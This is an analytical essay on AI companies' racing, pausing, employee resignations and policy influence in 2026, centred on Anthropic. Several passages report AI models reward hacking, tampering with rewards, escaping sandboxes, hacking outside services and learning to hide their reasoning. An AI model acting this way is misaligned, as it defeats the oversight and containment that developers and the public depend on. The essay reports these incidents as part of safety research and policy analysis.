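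Rivals can also copy a lower standard. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. If a leading company influences others as much as he believes, other developers may do the same.

### Two races at once

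Mowshowitz objects that rivals copy Anthropic's racing along with its safety standards. Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, its plan to design its own chips and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, but a rival that wanted to catch up would copy them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each rival has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if Anthropic has no influence on it. If Anthropic leads, its example reduces that chance by 20%, but the added pressure to hurry raises it by 15%. If Anthropic is a close second, its example reduces the chance by 15%, but the pressure raises it by 5%.

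| | Effect of the example | Effect of added pressure | Each rival's chance of causing a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | × 0.80 | × 1.15 | 18.4% |
| Anthropic is a close second | × 0.85 | × 1.05 | 17.9% |

With these numbers, second place is slightly safer, even though Anthropic's example is weaker from that position. Leading would be safer if it raised the danger by less than about 12%, rather than the assumed 15%. Nobody has measured either effect, so Amodei's belief that the strategy has worked and Mowshowitz's doubts about it both rest on judgement.

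Anthropic's defenders can reply that OpenAI and Google would race just as hard without Anthropic. That is plausible for late 2026, when OpenAI matched Anthropic's best model within eight days. But such a short lead also cannot do much to make other companies follow Anthropic's example, and which company is first matters less for safety as the gap between the leading companies narrows.

Mowshowitz also complains that the standard Anthropic sets is far too low. He thinks Amodei has to assume that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, since the strategy makes no sense otherwise. If alignment requires scientific advances that nobody has made, rivals that copy Anthropic perfectly will still build dangerous systems. In the example above, about nine-tenths of the danger remains whether Anthropic comes first or second.

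Some people at Anthropic partly agree. Like Hubinger, Carlsmith thinks no developer, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because frontier companies are unusually well placed to show how to test for dangers, share credible evidence of them and support regulation. This work is valuable even if Anthropic's current standard is too low, because it could persuade others that everyone needs a higher one.

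Whether a leading developer can raise safety standards elsewhere depends on whether people see its conduct clearly. If candidates and customers reward its reputation for safety instead of its practices, rivals learn to improve their reputations rather than their practices. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement by scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders who accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about.

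### What a company that builds AI owes everyone else

A company might raise its rivals' standards and still not have done enough, argues Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). The heads of AI companies say they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares is not sure whether this makes it moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life, or whether being paid billions of dollars to do so changes the answer. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to do everything possible to "change the circumstances".

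By this standard the race to the top is not enough, because it changes how companies race without stopping the race. Soares also expects the leaders of these companies to be frank about the danger, and he thinks Amodei has not been. When the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September 2026 whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei, by Soares's account, changed the subject. He insisted that Coxon's warnings were not mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Frankness matters for the race to the top as well, since Amodei says part of its value comes from telling the public about the risks.

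Amodei can answer that he is trying to change the circumstances. He has proposed legislation that would restrict his own company, let evaluators work inside it, and postponed a pretraining run. But he thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

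Carlsmith works for Anthropic, but his view is closer to Soares's. He believes that the benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk of building it, and that the only viable excuse is that someone else might build it anyway. In principle, he says, the solution is to make sure that nobody builds it until researchers know much more about how to make it safe. A company that relies on this excuse therefore has a particular duty to help bring that about. Neither argument requires Anthropic to give up its position immediately, but both imply that it should be willing to risk that position for an agreement that would stop everyone.

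### Whether careful employees should leave

Employees also face a choice about whether to give up their influence by leaving. Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and of caring more about beating each other than about safety. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed, and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

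A month later Bengio urged everyone at the frontier companies who prioritised safety to leave. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the idea that the United States must beat China in the race, and each company's belief that only it can be trusted with the technology. He wrote that LawZero needs time and people.

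The usual reply is that less conscientious people will replace anyone who stops. Benton said many safety researchers feel trapped by this argument because they may take part in something terrible if they continue. Coxon told *Time* that many of his colleagues had come to accept the race as inevitable and simply tried to do their own work as safely as possible.

The damage a departure does depends on the job. A company that loses an engineer who makes models more capable may slow down slightly until it finds a replacement, but one that loses someone responsible for catching dangerous behaviour may release the same model on the same day with less scrutiny. Carlsmith argues that a safety researcher can do good even at a company that does harm overall. Bengio's warning applies most strongly to work that both improves safety and helps the company sell the model, such as making the model more obedient.

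Anthropic's founding shows that leaving can have mixed results. Less than two years after its founders quit OpenAI, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and set off the race they had feared, though nobody knows whether they could have prevented it by staying. They created a competitor whose safety policy OpenAI may have copied, but that competitor now leads or nearly leads the field, so their departure also added to the race.

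People who leave today do not have to start another AI company. By joining METR, Benton can push for independent checks on all developers. A resignation can also attract far more attention than an internal memo, as Coxon's did. But each person can resign only once, and the company loses a critic who knows its systems.

A mass departure would also weaken the race to the top. Amodei's recruiting mechanism works because companies compete for people who care about safety. If these people refused to work for any frontier company, developers would have less reason to adopt practices that please them. A credible threat to leave might work better than leaving, because it would give the company a reason to change while the staff were still there.

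Staying also has drawbacks. Employees may gradually adopt their company's view of the world, and those who own its shares lose money if it holds back. Carlsmith has tried to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or published alignment research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. If its most careful employees have already left by then, fewer people inside the company will argue for dropping out.

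## Getting ahead now in order to slow down later

A developer that may one day have to drop out of the race could still compete now, build up a lead, and stop improving its models once they become dangerous. It would then work on safety until its rivals caught up, which people in the field call "spending" or "burning" the lead. On this view, holding back early wastes the lead by using it up before the extra time is most valuable.

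According to CA23, Anthropic's conduct suggests that it is following a version of this plan. Anthropic would race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead to do alignment research. It would then complete an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves so fast that they soon far surpass people, and gamble on a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to end the danger from AI for good. CA23 acknowledges that very few other plans for lasting safety are worked out from start to finish. Anthropic has not announced such a plan, and Amodei says he wants companies to slow down together.

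Racing now in order to slow down later makes sense only if time just before dangerous AI arrives is worth much more than time now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer brings dangerous AI forward by three months by competing, and gains a one-month lead over its rivals. It has given up three early months for one late month, so the late month must be worth more than three early ones. If there is only an even chance that the developer will stop once it has the lead, the late month must be worth more than six early ones.

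### Why a month late may be worth more than a month early

Researchers can learn more from better models. Amodei compares working on alignment in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models then could not act coherently on their own and were capable of little deception or hacking. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

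One of Anthropic's experiments supports him. It tested the effects of cheating during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards by trial and error and sometimes finds ways to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that researchers collected 80 training environments (sets of tasks with rewards) in which cheating was possible and deliberately trained a model on them. In simulated tests, the model then broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own rewards and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. It had behaved much better before this training. The researchers concluded that a model that learns to cheat in training can become willing to do serious harm for a high score. They could not have learned this from a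 model too weak to carry out a long attack.

Better models can also do some of the safety work. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the systems meant to contain them. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers) and found new routes to the internet, which engineers could then close.

Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study. They worked mostly on theory and small experiments, and one opponent of pauses cites their slow progress as evidence that a pause achieves little. But the field was also tiny then, which slowed progress too.

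Political support for slowing down has also grown. In 2023, people who wanted a pause had to rely mainly on predictions, but by the summer of 2026 they could point to real break-ins by AI agents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these incidents prompted the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed within hours.

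These are good reasons not to have paused in 2023, but they do not justify racing. Competing brings both useful and dangerous models sooner, so it does not by itself give researchers more time between the two. They get that time only if developers slow down once the useful models exist, so racing helps only if it puts a developer in a better position to slow down later.

Some safety work also cannot wait until the end. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of models will be safe. A company that waits until the end to slow down at all could by then have a model it has already failed to align.

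### How much lead there would be to spend

A participant in the online discussion *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* guessed that a well-run pause of one year could reduce the risk from about 40% to 20%, compared with a token effort. The pause would have to come at about the time when AI can do all AI research. A developer could get the same benefit by devoting half its computing power and researchers to safety for two years. The participant had very low confidence in these numbers. If the benefit accrued evenly over the year, a one-month pause would reduce the risk by 1.7 percentage points. A pause of eight days, Anthropic's lead in November 2026, would reduce it by less than half a point.

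CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead that it could use to slow down. A developer that pauses alone gains at most the time its rivals need to catch up, so this is far too little for a year-long pause. It falls even further short of what the AI Futures Project considers necessary. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. On that view, even the entire American lead over China would be too short.

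Recursive self-improvement could shrink the lead further. Suppose a rival is two months behind, and AI then doubles the speed of its research. The rival now needs only one month to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The leader would also give up more progress by stopping, because each month of research now produces twice as much, and this loss would be greatest just as its models became most dangerous.

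The managers might not notice that the time to slow down had come. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* predicts a period in which a training run might produce a deceptive model, but probably won't, while a more dangerous competitor is still training its own. At each point, one more run would seem safer than falling behind. The post also expresses doubt that a company could easily find harmless work for all the researchers who normally make its models more capable. This second problem looks easier to solve, because in April 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, along with some pretraining and reinforcement learning researchers, to security and related work. Most of the teams had finished by early summer. But moving people for a few months is easier than telling them to stop their research indefinitely.

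*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes the fear of falling behind at Anthropic, where Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team before leaving in the summer of 2026. Zarkesh writes that colleagues sincerely wanted to do good and believed Anthropic was more likely to do so than its competitors. This gave them an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and the bar for any decision that might lose Anthropic its lead became disturbingly high. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing ahead as desirable.

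Zarkesh's account is one person's impression, but it points to a weakness in the plan. To build a lead, a company has to hire, reward and promote people for staying ahead, and it then has to rely on those same people to give up the lead.

### The time developers gave up in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work for safety reasons. None of these measures was a full stop.

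| Developer and date | What it held back | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month | Flawed environments were piling up faster than staff could fix them |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
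| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | To add real-time monitoring and strengthen sandboxes |
| OpenAI, autumn | Training of its most capable models | Less than eight weeks | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next models | At least six weeks | To secure model weights and improve alignment |
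| Anthropic, announced in November | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days per model | A first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement |

#### The training pauses

Anthropic's April freeze came before any public incident. Its engineers had found that some training runs were accidentally rewarding or penalising the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. During the freeze, they flagged more than 10% of the training environments for problems such as opportunities to cheat, and allowed them back only after repairs.

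Even so, Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside company had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. A few days later, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic admitted that its security work in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It suspects that the work on training environments prevented something worse, but nobody can check this.

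OpenAI slowed down after its models hacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", although smaller training runs continued.

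OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The added computing may matter more than the two-week pause because it will be needed for as long as the monitoring continues.

Anthropic used its summer pause to build a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to escape from a test before they take effect. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that the company had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. Anthropic had resumed most of the paused work by the end of August.

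OpenAI soon had to stop again. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that in September a research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. By late October OpenAI had moved its training to offline environments and resumed. A second model got out within weeks of the first overhaul, which suggests that two weeks had not been enough.

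There is little sign that either company slowed down because the other had. Both paused in the same summer, but each after incidents involving its own models. Nolan reported that some people in the industry credited the employees' letter. One of them, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, hoped that next time companies would act before they lost control of anything.

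rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, pointed out that by late September both companies had released models that beat their earlier ones, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the companies may have done most of the training before they paused. But the top score on Epoch AI's index also rose about twice as fast between June and November as it had before. If the pauses slowed the frontier, something else sped it up by more.

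OpenAI did not lose its position by pausing either. It stopped some of its training twice, yet it still caught up with Anthropic's best model in November. The pauses may have set OpenAI back so little because Anthropic was also slowing down, or because they covered too little of the work to matter.

#### The six-week delay

Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run was more like the planned restraint that Amodei recommends, because it did not follow an accident. Lotz reported that Amodei disclosed the postponement on 30 November. OpenAI had already caught up by then, so Anthropic had no measurable lead to give up and risked falling behind. It could still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning, so customers may not notice the delay for months.

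It is too soon to know how rivals will respond to the disclosure. OpenAI and Google could use the six weeks to get ahead, or they could feel freer to take more time themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan after the summer pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Rivals have little reason to match a delay that they cannot verify and learn about only after it has begun.

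#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's two-week wait before using a new frontier model in capabilities research is easier to predict because it applies to every such model. It is also a voluntary trial of the kind of legal speed limit Amodei proposes. Testers can use the time to look for problems before the model helps build its successors.

The rule slows research by less than two weeks per model, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model. Suppose the new model makes research 50% faster. In two weeks with the old model, researchers do what would take just over nine days with the new one, so they lose less than five days. If the new model made research three times as fast, they would lose more than nine days. The rule therefore slows research more as recursive self-improvement gets stronger.

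The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's September essay, he thought the driver was offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85, whereas he would stop the car. Even if six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would add up to only twelve weeks.

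Two weeks is still long compared with recent leads. A rival eight days behind could finish an equivalent model before Anthropic's wait ended and immediately use it for capabilities research. Rivals also cannot see whether Anthropic is following the rule, although evaluators embedded at Anthropic might be able to confirm that it is.

### A pause as an alarm

A pause could make a company's warnings about AI more credible, regardless of the length of its lead. AI companies have warned for years about the technology they are building, but many people discount the warnings because the companies keep building it. Giving up a fortune to pause would be what economists call a costly signal, an act that is convincing because someone insincere would be unwilling to make the same sacrifice.

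A fictional news report published online in spring 2026 imagined Anthropic halting all development of new models. In the story, the company loses an estimated $150 billion to $250 billion in value. Critics who would normally suspect a publicity stunt cannot explain why a company would accept such a large loss for one, and several governments call for action. The author wanted to challenge the assumption that a pause would be futile because less careful companies would carry on. But in a later discussion, the author put the chance of adequate legislation below 50%, even if governments made a serious effort.

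Readers objected that the company in the story never explains what frightened it. One argued that the pause has failed if people still wonder why the company paused. The reader compared this with the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. The board said that he had not been "consistently candid" but gave the public no evidence, and he was back within days.

Another reader sketched a more plausible version, in which Anthropic has a two-month lead and finds that its newest model is dangerous. It spends the first month trying fixes in turn, starting with the cheapest, while losing perhaps $2 billion in value a day. The results are inconclusive, and employees are impatient to release one of the repaired models. The company gives up on fixing the problem alone only after half its lead is gone. It then shows its evidence to METR, the British institute and its rivals, and asks Congress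 to make everyone stop. In this version, the pause works as a warning because outsiders have checked the evidence behind it.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to signal to the Chinese government that the United States is serious. He would then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. A single company could send only a weak signal by pausing, because the other American developers would still be training new models.

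The partial pauses of 2026 were also weak signals, because outsiders could not easily tell how much the two companies gave up by pausing, and both went on releasing better models. The pauses did at least show that the companies considered the incidents serious enough to interrupt profitable work.

### The grey zone

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for version 3.0, thinks that a pause meant as a warning could backfire. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but also cannot persuade most people that it is high. He expects Anthropic to spend a long time in this zone. A company that paused there would seem to be raising a false alarm.

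He points to the safeguards against biological weapons that Anthropic added in May 2025, when it could no longer show that the risk was low. The company then spent more than nine months looking for better evidence, in part by running a well-funded randomised controlled trial, but in February 2026 it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Under those conditions, Karnofsky expected a company that paused alone to look "deluded and over-alarmist". Its rivals would be encouraged and probably find it easier to raise money and hire. He also thinks a company that wants everyone to stop may have more influence while it is ahead, just as a chess player who is winning can offer a draw more credibly than one who is losing. This is another argument for building a lead, though it works only if the company actually offers to stop if the others do.

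Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Participants in *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* disagreed about whether xAI was one of them. One doubted that xAI was close to the frontier, since it was selling much of its computing power to Anthropic. The same participant suggested that Elon Musk might cooperate with a serious pause because he has often called superintelligence dangerous.

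The grey zone has narrowed since Karnofsky wrote, because AI agents broke into real companies over the summer, by the developers' own account. But the damage was small, and the case for a catastrophe still rests on forecasts, such as Amodei's worry that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Someone who doubts that forecast can accept every fact about the break-ins and still think better sandboxes are enough.

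The grey zone is equally a problem for a company that plans to quietly use its lead to slow down. The company intends to stop when its models become dangerous, but it may never get a clear sign that they have. It may stop too late if it waits for proof, or use up a lead of a few weeks long before the danger arrives if it stops at the first doubt. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, and has written privately about what they might be. But he has very little confidence that anyone could define them precisely enough for a company to commit in advance to pausing.

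## How a developer's prominence becomes influence on policy

Karnofsky's comparison with a chess player who offers a draw relies on people listening more closely to a company that is winning. If this is true of legislators and officials, a developer that holds back loses some of its ability to get safety rules passed. How much it loses depends on why they listen. They may need its models or money, or they may think it knows its subject.

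Political scientists distinguish two kinds of business power. A company uses instrumental power when it hires lobbyists, pays for campaigns or meets officials. It can have structural power without doing anything, because officials who want investment, jobs and tax revenue avoid decisions that might drive the company away. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses the political economist Susan Strange's broader definition of structural power as the power to shape the frameworks within which others act. By this definition, a company has structural power if other businesses have to build on its chips or models.

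Structural power is of limited use to a developer that wants stricter rules. It rests on the fear that investment will go elsewhere, which gives officials a reason to reject such rules. It also belongs mostly to the AI industry as a whole. When Bessent said that the United States could not pause, he was worried about China, not about any particular American company. If Anthropic shrank, officials would be just as reluctant to slow the industry down. A safety-focused developer therefore has to rely mainly on instrumental power.

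### What experts said in early 2024

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts how the industry influences American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most.

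| Channel | Interviews that named it (out of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, hearings) | 13 |
| Academic capture (influencing researchers whom policymakers consult) | 10 |
| Information management (choosing what to reveal) | 9 |
| Status (policymakers defer to people they look up to) | 7 |
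| Media capture (influencing journalists) | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much companies achieved through it. Most interviewees did not believe the industry had already captured American AI policy, in the sense that its influence had produced rules that served it at the public's expense. They worried more about weak rules than about strict ones designed to keep out competitors, which only three interviews discussed. One economist thought such rules made little difference when a training run already cost a billion dollars.

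A more recent and more pessimistic study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), identified 249 instances of methods that companies use to capture regulation, and called for the public to treat the problem as an emergency. The most common methods were shaping the debate and evading existing laws or interpreting them contentiously. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation. The count does not show how many attempts succeeded, but both studies ranked influence over the terms of debate at or near the top.

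### Testimony and private advice

A company can be heard in public without leading the market. Amodei testified before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, four months after Anthropic released its first chatbot. The other two witnesses, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, were professors who did not sell AI models.

Private advice depends more on what a company has built. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies about its Mythos model before letting outsiders use it. A professor could have warned the officials that AI might one day find software flaws on a large scale, but only Anthropic could tell them what its unreleased model had found.

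This advantage has drawbacks for the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. Embedded evaluators would give officials someone else to ask. They would also make it less important for a safety-focused company to have the best model, because officials could learn about dangers in rivals' models without relying on the rivals themselves.

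### How company practices became California law

Karnofsky helped METR design the first frontier safety policies, partly so that governments could later turn company practices into rules. He has found that officials care a lot about whether a practice is feasible, and that it is much easier for them to require something developers already do. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the clearest example of a law that turns existing company practices into requirements.

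In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53 by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic had asked for changes and then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and an incident-reporting system, all of which Wiener included in SB 53.

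On 8 September 2025, in the last week before the legislature's final vote, Anthropic became the first major developer to publicly endorse the bill. Newsom signed it three weeks later. In the exchange with Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei said that Anthropic had "played a key role" when supporting regulation was "politically perilous", and that it had argued for a stronger version. An earlier draft, for example, would have required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

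#### What the law took from company policies

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect model weights and use outside assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies that covered most of this. The law's main additions were penalties, a duty to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers. The legislature adopted the parts of company practice that burden developers least, and did not require developers to say when they would halt development, although many of their own policies did.

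This fits what a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues, that large companies may want the law to reflect their existing practices so that competitors have to match them. Amodei hopes for a similar result from the race to the top, so we cannot tell from Anthropic's support for SB 53 whether it was acting for safety or for its own advantage. But SB 53 did little to shut out small competitors, because its framework requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, also finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

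#### Whether a smaller organisation could have done it

Non-profits did much of the work. METR had the original idea, and groups including Encode, where Calvin works, sponsored the bill. Newsom had vetoed the same senator's previous bill, and Li, Chayes and Cuéllar gave him an independent reason to sign this one.

None of them could show from experience that a frontier developer could follow such a policy and still compete. A small company could have shown this only in part; the start-up Magic, for example, did not have to apply its policy to a product with millions of users. By 2025, though, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had policies, so legislators no longer needed Anthropic's example to know that such policies were feasible.

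The bill's supporters may still have needed Anthropic's endorsement. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described trade associations that lobby against almost all AI regulation and give officials the impression that the whole industry agrees. A non-profit cannot dispel that impression, because nobody expects it to speak for the industry, but Anthropic could. Nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed the bill without Anthropic's support. If that support did make the difference, it did so even though OpenAI had far more revenue at the time and Anthropic did not have the highest-scoring model.

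### Lobbying and campaign money

Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and that industry organisations hired 85% of them. Few of their interviewees mentioned donations, but the interviews took place before AI became an issue in American elections.

In 2026 two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that committees backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI rules and punish the legislators behind them. The largest such network is Leading the Future. Its main opponent, Public First, supports regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20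 million donation to Public First Action, the organisation behind the Public First network.

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, written for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) tracked the spending. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores. Much of Leading the Future's money came from an OpenAI executive or investors in OpenAI. By 26 October, it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million in cash.

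It is hard to tell what this money achieved. Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York, lost his primary in June, but he said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". In November, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, as did the committees' biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Republicans generally did badly in that election, so these results are weak evidence that voters were rejecting the industry's views.

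A developer can pay for this kind of politics without leading the market. Both networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, which Anthropic takes in about every seven hours at its mid-2026 rate. A company a tenth of its size could match that spending with three days' revenue, and a few rich supporters could match it without any company's money.

### Public attention

Developers also influence policy by changing what the public worries about. In August 2025 Anthropic published a report on how criminals were misusing Claude. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the consulting firm Forrester recommended the report as essential reading for heads of corporate security. A laboratory without a product could not have written the report, because it would not have had enough users to see how criminals work.

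A prominent developer can draw attention to a proposal without getting governments to act on it. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called on the world's leading laboratories to slow down or pause together. The White House did not support the proposal. Two days earlier, it had issued an executive order that preferred voluntary partnerships to mandatory approval of models. Sacks repeated his charge that Anthropic wanted the government to protect its market position. According to Fudan University's analysis, Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public when it made the appeal, and it released Fable 5 five days later.

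Individuals can attract as much attention as companies. Coxon did when he resigned, although he had no product or lobbyists. People listened partly because he had worked at two frontier developers and was giving up his job.

### When a government depends on a company

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and military contractors also built Claude into their own products. This should have given Anthropic some structural power, because officials who rely on a product have a reason to accept the supplier's terms.

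Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

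The California court considered these threats inconsistent because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. The second threat also shows that a government that cannot do without a product may take control of it instead of accepting the supplier's conditions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies soon began cutting it off. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and it feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

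The Pentagon had little trouble finding replacements. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks for lawful operations. A successful business and one of the best models gave Anthropic little bargaining power while close competitors were willing to accept the government's terms.

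#### The court rulings

Hegseth used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company challenged him in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocked Trump's ban and one of the two designations |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic |
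| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Federal appeals court in Washington | Received Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and did not dispute that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model the military was already using. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

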